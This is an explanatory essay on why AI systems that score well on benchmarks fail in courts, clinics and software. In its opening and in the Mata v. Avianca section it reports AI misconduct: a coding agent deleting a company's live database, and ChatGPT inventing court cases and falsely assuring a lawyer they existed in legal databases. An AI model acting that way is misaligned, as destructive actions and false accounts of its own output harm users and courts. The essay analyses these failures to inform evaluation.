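# Why AI systems that pass tests fail in courts, clinics and live software

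## What must hold for a test score to predict performance in use

Before people rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone usually tests it on an exam, a set of past cases or a batch of simulated jobs, and counts how often it gets the right result. The system is then deployed, which means that its real users apply it to real tasks, where its output has consequences. Deployment has gone wrong in several lines of work. In March 2023 a New York law firm filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, as the federal judge Castel (2023) found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. At one Michigan health system, the first version of a sepsis alert that hundreds of US hospitals had installed missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, according to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.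 In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, though the cloud provider says it restored the data, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The sepsis alert was a prediction model that calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. The other two systems ran on large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text and underlie chatbots and most current agents. An agent is an LLM that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or change a database. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare systems.

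In late 2026 the strongest models solve research problems in mathematics and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so it would be a mistake to blame such failures on ignorance. But the models' abilities are uneven. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of that report, describes systems that may solve advanced problems and still struggle with simpler ones. It also reports that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world.

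Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it does a task, and how bad its failures are. This definition of reliability follows *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), who drew it from engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They ask whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes when someone rephrases the instruction or a tool times out, whether its stated confidence tracks its success, and how much damage it does when it fails. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two agent benchmarks. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little. The newer models judged their own confidence better and broke fewer rules, but their results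 still varied from run to run. The study used only one software set-up for each benchmark, so other set-ups might give different results.

Two systems with the same accuracy can behave very differently, as the clinic example below shows. Capability makes reliability redundant only when a system succeeds on every task anyone will ever bring to it, because such a system cannot be inconsistent.

### What a score records

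A benchmark score is an average. The tester runs the system on $n$ tasks, marks each result $s_i$ as 1 for right or 0 for wrong, and reports

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i.$$

In a test, the system usually gets one attempt at each task. The inputs are clean, the tester already knows the answer, and the question goes straight to the system rather than through a user. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, hold that a score from such a test at best measures performance relative to one dataset and one narrowly specified problem. Even predicting performance on new tasks of the same kind needs some justification. In their account, the prediction is justified if the test data are independent of the system (so nobody trained it on them), the tasks are independent random draws from a single population, and there are enough of them.

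*New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the larger population of similar questions, and it is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of them. Neither measures how a system performs for a patient or a client. Yet according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities.

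### The seven premises

To get from "it passed the test" to "it will be reliable in use", one has to assume at least the following.

1. The test tasks resemble the work.
2. The scoring penalises the errors that matter in use.
3. Real inputs resemble the test inputs.
4. What the test measures stands for the outcome people want.
5. Users get from the system what testers get.
6. A system that succeeds at a task once will succeed at it again.
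7. The remaining failures are mild, or someone will catch them.

Most of these conditions resemble concepts in the theory of psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines *content validity* as the degree to which the tasks in a test represent all the important aspects of the thing tested. *Ecological validity* is the test's relevance to real settings. Test tasks can differ from real tasks in either respect and still share their label. For example, a legal benchmark may supply the relevant documents with each question, whereas a lawyer has to find them and check that they are still good law, but both are called "legal tasks".

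A scoring rule can rank a worse answer above a better one. On ImageNet, for years the leading benchmark for image recognition, a system had five guesses per photograph and was marked right if any of them matched the label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" get full marks. A list with two other breeds of schnauzer, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets no marks, even if the picture shows a dog sitting in a street.

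The premise about inputs differs from the one about tasks because the inputs can change while the task stays the same, as when a system looks for the same disease in scans from a different machine. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set with new photographs, following the original method, existing systems did 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which system is better, but give much weaker support to claims about how often any of them will be right. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing between two products than for deciding whether either is good enough.

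People often want an outcome that no test can observe directly, such as a patient's recovery, so testers measure something easier to observe. It is also easy to miss the assumption that users resemble testers, who write complete questions and know what a good answer looks like. Some agent benchmarks include a user simulated by another LLM, but *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that these simulated users can introduce errors of up to 9 percentage points, depending on the demographic group they imitate.

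Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow an image from Kane, a theorist of educational testing, in which the steps of the argument are spans of a bridge, and one failed span can bring down the inference even if the others stand. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) adds that each step may be sound and the steps may still not connect. In Reynolds's hypothetical case, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the documents, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in a research tool's drafts. However, the tool omits a controlling case (a decision the court must follow) on 20% of requests, and the lawyers' review does not include a fresh search. Both findings remain true, but neither covers omissions, and a fifth of the finished memos are defective. The evidence for the premises therefore has to concern the same system, the same sort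 of cases and the same kind of error.

If a premise fails, the score is no longer a reason to expect the system to do well, though this doesn't show that it will do badly. A firm can instead sample its own requests, measure the defects in the finished memos, and decide on that basis, without settling whether the model has "legal reasoning". Reynolds calls this *replacement*, since the local study replaces the benchmark argument and neither supports nor refutes the benchmark's broader claim.

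### A clinic and a score of 95%

Suppose a system answers 190 of 200 medical exam questions correctly, and a clinic with 10,000 visits a year is considering using it for advice at each visit.

The first thing to work out is how firm the 95% is. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the results divided by $\sqrt{n}$, a method that NIST accepts for generalized accuracy:

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05}}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.015.$$

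About two standard errors either way gives a range of 92% to 98%. If the 200 questions are a fair sample, the clinic can conclude that the system would score in that range on a much longer exam of the same kind, that it has a great deal of medical knowledge, and that it would very probably outscore another system that got 80% on the same questions.

If every visit were one more exam question, a 95% score would predict about 500 errors in 10,000 visits a year, though the result would be compatible with anything from 200 to 800. But visits differ from exam questions, so the score doesn't establish that 9,500 visits will go well. The true error rate might be lower, because exam writers favour difficult cases and many visits are routine. It might also be higher, because an exam question comes with the relevant facts already selected, while a patient may leave out the one that matters. A visit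 may also require several judgements. If it requires five, each right 95% of the time and independent of the others, all five are right in 77% of visits, and about 2,260 visits a year contain at least one error.

The score also doesn't show how errors are distributed. On a 200-question test, one system might always fail the same ten questions, all on drug doses for children, while another has a 5% chance of failing any question on each attempt. Both have an expected score of 95%. Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by running each task several times, taking the success rate $p$ for each, and averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over the tasks. The result is 1 for a system that always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and 0 for one that does each half the time. The first system gets 1 and the second 0.81. Once the clinic has found the pattern in the first system's errors, it can send children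 elsewhere, but the second system's errors aren't concentrated in any group of patients that the clinic could redirect.

The severity of errors is even harder to judge from an exam score. Each of the ten wrong answers loses the same mark, whether the error was an outdated term or a missed heart attack. Suppose the clinic reviews them and finds none that would have endangered a patient. A system that makes dangerous errors 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of making none in 200 questions ($0.985^{200} \approx 0.05$), so this result does not rule out a rate that high, which would mean 150 dangerous errors in 10,000 visits. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes the same limit in its own carefully corrected tests, some of which have as few as 100 questions. A test that small may not distinguish an error rate of zero from one of 1%.

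If the clinic has a doctor check everything, the doctor may catch a smaller share of errors than a study of an older system would suggest. Suppose four fifths of the older system's errors were obvious and doctors caught all of them, while the rest were plausible and doctors caught half. They would have caught 90% overall, and at that rate they would miss only 50 of the better system's 500 errors. But if 400 of those errors are plausible and 100 are obvious, the same doctors working just as carefully would miss 200. These figures are invented, but the pattern is worth taking seriously because, according to Reynolds, systems with high scores may make more fluent errors, which reviewers are more likely to trust.

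### Failed tests and failed inferences

The exam in the clinic example was sound and every answer was marked correctly, so if the clinic made a mistake, it was in what it inferred from the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt an account in which validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, so one result can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that predictive accuracy cannot substitute for external validity, which concerns whether evidence extends to the people, circumstances, periods and workflows of actual use.

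A test can also score answers incorrectly. This is common among agent benchmarks, where a program usually has to decide whether a long piece of work succeeded. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten widely used agent benchmarks and found flawed scoring of outcomes in seven. It also found relative errors of up to 100% in estimates of agents' performance.

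Such flaws often make a system look worse than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of those problems had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, close to the 19% that the leading system still got wrong. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, because earlier work had found errors in them. The agents' accuracy was higher on the other 26. Their measured calibration, the match between confidence and success, also improved, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

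A published failure rate can come from a flawed test and also lack the evidence from the place of use needed to predict performance there. Correcting the answer key fixes only the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined a well-known test of whether health chatbots under-triage, meaning that they advise less urgent care than the patient's condition requires. It tested six leading models on the four cases behind the original headline figure. The under-triage rate was 17% with the original answer format, 21% with everyday wording and a forced choice of letter, and 50% with free text. All the free-text answers counted as misses advised same-day care, and most were conditional plans that depended on the patient's next message, which the test never sent.

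## Do exams and benchmarks resemble the work?

An exam score is evidence of ability to do a job only if the exam tests the abilities that the job requires. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The ability is called a "construct" because testers cannot observe legal skill or clinical judgement directly and have to infer it from behaviour. The psychologist Samuel Messick, who shaped the modern theory of testing, described two ways a test can fall short. It can leave out part of the ability, as a driving test with no time on the road would, and so lack content validity. Its scores can also depend on something other than the ability, as when slow readers fail a mathematics exam because the questions are wordy. Both problems affect the tests that AI systems have passed.

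### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, then its newest model, had passed a simulation of the bar exam, which US law graduates take to get a licence to practise. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which put it around the top 10% of test takers and was enough to pass in every state that uses this version of the exam.

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so the same score can have very different percentiles in different groups. States hold the bar exam in February and July, and many February candidates are people who failed in July. Suppose a score is higher than those of 90% of repeat candidates but only 60% of first-time candidates. It would be at the 84th percentile if 80% of the candidates were repeaters ($0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 60$), but at the 66th if only 20% were.

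Eric Martínez argued in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that OpenAI's figure appeared to rest on February results from Illinois. Martínez kept GPT-4's score and changed the comparison group, with these estimates:

| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates (OpenAI's claim) | about 90th | not given |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
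| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The drop in the last row needs no new information about GPT-4. Everyone who failed scored below it, so leaving them out removes only people it had beaten. If a share $f$ of the group failed, the percentile among those who passed is

$$\frac{F(x) - f}{1 - f}.$$

A failure rate of about 27% is enough to turn a 62nd percentile into a 48th.

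GPT-4 still passes the exam in the re-evaluation. Its essay ranking is more relevant here than the headline result, because arguing from a set of facts is closer to a lawyer's work than picking an option. GPT-4 ranked lower on the essays, and Martínez also questioned how the original graders had marked them. But even the written parts of the exam leave out legal research. Candidates write the essays from memory, and for the practical exercise the examiners give them a file and a small library of cases. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, so its percentiles are out of date, but the exam doesn't test legal research in those models either.

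### How options help with medical questions

Most questions in medical licensing exams briefly describe a patient and offer four or five options, one of them correct. A candidate can score without making the diagnosis by ruling out implausible options, recognising an answer they wouldn't have thought of themselves, or noticing which option fits the pattern of the others. Language models can exploit such patterns even without seeing the question. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models saw only the options and still beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases.

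In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reason through medical questions or match familiar patterns. They replaced the right option with "none of the other answers". Someone who has worked out the diagnosis can see that it is missing and choose the new option, but someone looking for the most familiar match to the symptoms will probably choose a wrong one. On 68 such questions, all six models did worse than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, lost about 9 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B lost about 38. The sample was small and newer models have replaced all six, but the large spread suggests that models with similar exam scores had reached their answers in different ways.

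Lasik and colleagues used the same substitution on a far larger scale, as one of four changes to Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. Some questions listed numbered statements and offered options such as "1, 3 and 4", so the researchers removed the options and required the model to list every true statement. They also deleted options such as "C and D are correct" and had the model select all the right answers. Where a question made sense without options, they turned it into an open question and had another LLM grade the reply. In all, they altered about 26,000 questions, 68% of the set.

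The best of the 21 models Lasik and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-122B, got 77% of the original questions right and 47% of the altered ones, averaged over the three changes that kept a fixed answer key. Its score fell by 28.4 points on the English versions of the exams and 31 on the Polish ones. It averaged 63% on the open questions. They didn't test flagship commercial models, whose scores might have fallen less.

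Some of this loss comes from stricter marking. Errors compound here as they did in the clinic visits that required several judgements. A model that is right about each of five statements 90% of the time gets the whole list right only 59% of the time. When the model could see the original options, it may have needed to be sure of only one or two statements to rule out every combination but one. A drop of 30 points therefore doesn't mean 30% of the questions tested nothing.

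The substitution is also flawed, because a system that always chose "none of the answers is correct" would get full marks on the altered questions. A small medical model, MediPhi, improved on the Polish exams because it favoured that option. The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the questions. On unaltered questions, Meditron3-70B averaged 17% with older instructions that included a sample answer, and 56% when the researchers simplified the instructions and restricted the output to valid answers.

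*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, November 2026) reports results for fourteen models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. The two strongest models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, date from the summer of 2026. Both scored 94.7% on questions from the US licensing exam, where the reference score for human experts is 87%. Twelve of the models then answered the same questions without the answer options, on the three benchmarks whose answers are more than a yes, no or maybe. Their average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost about 24 points or more, and the two that Google had specialised for medicine lost the most, 40 and 37.6 points.

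Blind guessing explains only part of that difference. A model that can produce the answer to 50.9% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest should get about 63%. To reach 82.3%, it has to pick the right option on about 64% of the questions it couldn't answer without the options. Eliminating wrong options and recognizing the right one must account for much of the difference.

Recognising a correct answer also takes knowledge, and doctors presumably do better with options in front of them too, though the researchers did not give them the open questions. The marking may also have been too strict. A judge model compared each free-text reply with the official answer, and an outside expert, a veterinarian, agreed with 49 of 50 of its verdicts. That check tests whether the judge applied the answer key properly more than whether the key ruled out medically defensible replies. When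 a senior physician reviewed disagreements between expert markers and the judge in the Polish study, some involved a valid alternative reading of the question or an answer less specific than the official one. Still, a doctor at work doesn't get four options, so the lower, free-text score is more relevant to a clinic that wants a system to suggest diagnoses. The multiple-choice score may be more relevant if the system helps a doctor choose among diagnoses already being considered.

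### Memorised questions

Exam questions circulate online, and developers train models on large amounts of online text. Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or their answers. The model can then score well by recalling answers, which will not help with a patient whose case differs from the test questions.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for contamination by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to rebuild the question. The strongest models rebuilt about one in four questions, and the weakest about one in eleven. A specific clinical case is hard to guess from four drug names, so this looks like evidence of memory, though a capable model can sometimes infer the question when the options are distinctive. The models that rebuilt the most questions also scored highest on the exams. This could be because memory produced the scores,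 or because better models are better at both tasks.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared each model's accuracy on the questions it could rebuild with its accuracy on the others. The averages were 88.4% and 81.0%. The second figure should have been much lower if the scores had depended mainly on memorised questions.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. For a model that can rebuild 27% of the questions, a 7.4-point advantage on those questions adds about 2 points to its overall score ($0.27 \times 7.4$). Without the answer options, the advantage grows to 14.5 points and adds about 4. These estimates may be too high, because an easy question is probably easier both to rebuild and to answer, or too low, because a model might have retained the answer to a question it cannot rebuild. Lasik and colleagues reached a similar view using a contamination probe,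 which gave fairly low readings for most models on exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026. If models had memorised the older papers, the readings should have been lower for 2026, but they were not clearly lower.

Memorisation probably helps a little on these exams, but it cannot account for most of a high score. The printed answer options account for much more. Replacing the questions with new multiple-choice ones would therefore remove the distortion from memorisation but leave the larger one from the options.

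### Right answers and missing parts

A model can also choose the right option for a bad reason. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika et al., 2026) tested four open models, all small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware, on the Spanish exam for specialist training posts. The three larger models would have ranked roughly between 600th and 3,000th in the country, high enough to choose nearly any specialty. On questions for which physicians had published explanations, the study compared the models' reasons with the physicians'. Depending on the model, 13 to 38% of the correct answers included a clinically unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, and another LLM did the grading, so the range is approximate.

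Their experiment with images is easier to interpret. Two of the models could process images, and 171 of the exam's usable questions included one, such as a scan. The models' accuracy stayed the same when the researchers removed the image or replaced it with one from a different question. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that these models could read scans.

These experiments change the form of exam questions but still leave out the parts of medicine that written exams omit, which according to Lasik and colleagues include taking a history, examining the patient, communicating uncertainty and deciding on incomplete information. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested a small part of what is missing. Ten models each correctly answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions on clinical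 guidelines. The researchers also gave them 365 real, de-identified laboratory reports that didn't state the clinical problem, so the models had to notice what was wrong before applying a guideline. The models earned between 18% and 45% of the available points on these reports. On average, they earned 77% of the points for picking out the relevant findings but only 16% for their recommendations.

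The two levels differ in format and grading as well as realism. The guideline questions were multiple choice, while the laboratory cases needed long answers that graders checked against a list. Some items on the list required the model to name a supporting source, which a sound answer might omit, and longer answers tended to earn more points. The gap in scores is therefore not a clean measure of lost ability. Still, a hospital cannot choose between models using a test on which they all score 97% or more. OpenEvidence, a system made for clinicians, came seventh of ten when the researchers stated the clinical question and supplied the facts, but first on the laboratory reports.

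### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Coding benchmarks take their tasks from real projects, but their scoring can differ from how those projects evaluate a solution. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that people reported in open-source software. The agent writes a change to the code, known as a patch, and gets the point if the patched software passes a set of automated tests. In the actual project, a maintainer would read the patch and decide whether to merge it into the software.

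For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects whether they would merge 296 AI-written patches covering 95 problems. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, and the maintainers were not told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary and expressed every result as a share of it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

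After this adjustment, the automated scores were on average 24 points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates. Without it the gap was 35 points. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have made it into the software. Some of the rejections were for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests do not check. In other cases the maintainer judged that the patch did not fix the reported problem, or that it broke something else. The tests were thus incomplete even as a check on whether the code worked. (As OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found, tests can also err the other way and reject good code, though METR saw this in only one of 27 problems it checked.)

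METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the defects, and does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise after comments from the maintainer. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they would normally run. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may not hold for the models of late 2026.

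A patch can also save time without being ready to merge. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes data suggesting that newer models speed software developers up, whereas the models of early 2025 slowed experienced ones down. METR considers this measurement unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or held back some of their work, and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest. A benchmark score measures neither the share of patches that are ready to merge nor the time saved.

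Developers have begun moving to a harder successor, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The new benchmark covers four programming languages instead of one. Harder problems make it easier to tell strong models apart, but the score still leaves out whether a maintainer would accept the code.

### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses human evaluators to score the work of AI agents. Its 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already completed, come from fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and produces the finished work. Three evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client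 would accept it as at least equally good. The headline figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects that meet this standard, with no partial credit.

In an October 2025 test of six AI agents on freelance projects, the best agent succeeded on 2.5%, or about 6 of 240. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing or unfinished parts in 36%, and corrupted or empty files in 18%. In one typical failure, an agent submitted an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The same agents were getting high scores on other benchmarks, so anyone relying on those scores would have badly overestimated how well they could do freelance work.

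The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result had risen from that low score to 15.8% by mid-2026. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 of 240 projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In thirteen months, agents went from failing almost every project to doing about two in five as well as the paid professional had. A low score on a realistic test is evidence about the agents available at the time, and it can go out of date as quickly as a high score on an exam.

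The rise comes from both better models and better working conditions. For the mid-2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 or $150 a project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The same model would probably do worse with fewer resources. But the latest jump is hard to attribute to working conditions alone, because Anthropic lists the preceding model, Fable 5.1, at 17.9% in the same table.

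Human judges were essential. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, while people had given it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the three-dimensional model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the design file to catch this. The automated judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so the ranking was more dependable than the rates, as with ImageNet.

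Even a perfect score would leave a good deal of remote work untested. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Each brief also contains everything the agent needs, because it comes from the professional who finished the job. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that progress on such benchmarks should go along with real usefulness, but that high scores would not mean AI can take over whole occupations, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

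Epoch AI, the research group that published their analysis, has since tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the model has to gather the context itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the points. This score is the share of requirements met, so it can't be compared directly with an automation rate. A research plan that meets two thirds of its requirements may need an hour's editing or may be useless. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch compared, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it sets for employees.

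### The comparison with human trainees

Someone might object that this holds AI to an unfair standard. A licensing exam doesn't test everything a doctor does. Medical graduates who pass it spend years working under supervision, and a new lawyer in a firm usually has a senior colleague reading the drafts. By this argument, if an exam is an acceptable filter for people despite its omissions, it should be acceptable for machines.

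Exam results are meaningful, and a system that failed the medical licensing exam would be a poor candidate for giving medical advice. But medical graduates spend years working under supervision because passing the exam doesn't show that they are ready to work alone. Someone who relies on a model's exam score to use it unsupervised is skipping the stage that makes the exam an acceptable test for people.

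The same score also implies different things about a person and a model. A person who passes a medical exam has usually spent years in lectures and on wards, and has picked up other abilities there, such as reading a scan or noticing that a patient looks ill. The exam doesn't need to test all of these abilities because people who have some of them tend to have the rest. That isn't always true of models. On the Spanish exam, for example, their accuracy on picture questions didn't depend on the pictures. Similarly, the Remote Labor Index found that agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents finish some work in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail at quick jobs such as transcribing music. Employers rely on their experience with people to judge what else a high-scoring candidate can do, and that judgment may be wrong for a model.

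An organisation could instead give a model its own period of supervised work, with experts reviewing its output on the organisation's real cases before anyone relies on it. In one respect this would work better than it does for people, because what reviewers learn about one copy of a model applies to every other copy with the same set-up. But developers replace models every few months, and even an improved version can make a supervisor's record of the system's errors out of date. Fable 5.2, for example, did more than twice as well as Fable 5.1 on freelance projects. The organisation would therefore have to repeat at least part of the trial with each new version.

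## Invented cases in court filings

Suppose two legal research systems each answer 80 of 100 test questions correctly. On each of the other 20, one replies "I don't know" and the other invents a court decision, which is a form of hallucination (output that states something false or unsupported as fact). Most benchmarks would give both systems 80%, because ordinary scoring penalises an invented case no more than a blank. But a lawyer could work safely with the first system and might face a disciplinary board because of the second. A score predicts performance in use only if the scoring penalises the errors that matter there.

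### Fake cases, false quotations and misdescribed cases

Lawyers support an argument by citing earlier decisions, often with a short quotation and a summary of what the court held. A fabricated case, meaning a decision that no court ever issued, is the easiest citation error to catch because anyone can look up the citation in a free online database and find no match. The best-known example is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which ChatGPT invented for a New York lawyer in 2023.

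A false quotation attributes words to a real decision that does not contain them. Looking up the citation won't reveal the error, because the case exists. The reader has to search the decision for the quoted words. In *Fahey v. Wally's Las Vegas*, a federal case in Nevada, a man representing himself used five such quotations and got a warning from the court in January 2026, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions.

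A misdescribed case is real but does not support the point the brief cites it for, and someone has to read and understand the decision to find that out. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool to revise the brief without checking its citations, and filed a corrected version. The lawyer had removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions, so a search for invented quotations would have found nothing.

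### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's side needed court decisions holding that a bankruptcy pauses the two-year period.

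His lawyer Steven Schwartz, who had always practised in state courts, did the research. He turned to ChatGPT after Fastcase, a legal search service, had not helped, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. He asked for supporting cases, and ChatGPT supplied names, citations and holdings. When he asked whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake, it replied that they were real and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial databases of US law. ChatGPT had not looked in either database. It had produced this answer, like the citations, by predicting plausible text, so the answer was no evidence that the cases existed.

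On 1 March 2023 a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the brief after reading it for style. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the points made. They named seven they could not find. The court also searched without success, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. By then Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, though his testimony leaves unclear whether he did so before the brief was filed. On 25 April he and LoDuca nevertheless submitted excerpts of eight decisions, including *Varghese*, and ChatGPT had written the excerpts from the fake ones.

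The text of *Varghese* superficially resembles a judgment. It names real federal judges and has a docket number that belongs to a different case. Castel, the judge in Mata's lawsuit, called its legal analysis "gibberish". The text begins with a claim over a man's death, which turns into a claim by a passenger who missed a flight because of overbooking. It relies on other decisions that do not exist. It also cites a real Supreme Court decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, but dates it to 2008 instead of 1996 and cites it for a bankruptcy rule that the decision did not discuss.

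In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Charlotin counts ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misdescribed cases in the filings in Mata, the lawsuit that made invented cases famous. Checking only whether each case existed would have missed the false quotation and the misdescriptions.

### Invented witnesses in a murder appeal

In 2026 a similar failure affected the facts presented in a criminal case. Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in New Mexico, used ChatGPT to prepare the opening brief in an appeal against a client's murder conviction. Scarcella (2026) reported in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* that the brief contained testimony from people who did not exist, including police testimony. The state's Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt and fined him.

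The court's order names four invented witnesses, according to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026). The brief also attributed false testimony to three real people and misrepresented two of the court's own decisions. Some of the false testimony could have hurt the client. One passage claimed that a real witness had testified about threats from the defendant, which the witness had never mentioned.

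Aarons told the justices that he had assumed ChatGPT would produce a "bulletproof summary of proceedings" and that he had not compared it with the transcript (Olaque, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*). A citation checker would not have helped with the witnesses, because no public database lists who testified at a trial and only the transcript could show that they were missing.

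### How a model completes a citation without a case

The citation for *Varghese*, "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", refers to a 2019 decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, at page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. A language model learns the form of such citations from the many examples in its training data. It can also learn looser patterns, for example that recent decisions are in high-numbered volumes and that cases about flights tend to have an airline as the defendant. But no pattern determines which case starts on a given page, so a model can't work that out without having the record in its training data or looking it up.

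A model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. When it has no record of a suitable case, it can still fill in every part of a citation with likely text. The result often points to a real page with a different case on it. The invented opinion *Varghese*, for example, cites *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital* at volume 738, page 1153 of the Federal Reporter's second series, where the actual case is *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*. Briefs in murder appeals also have a regular form. They usually recount what the police and the eyewitnesses said, so a model can write that part even when it has no testimony to draw on.

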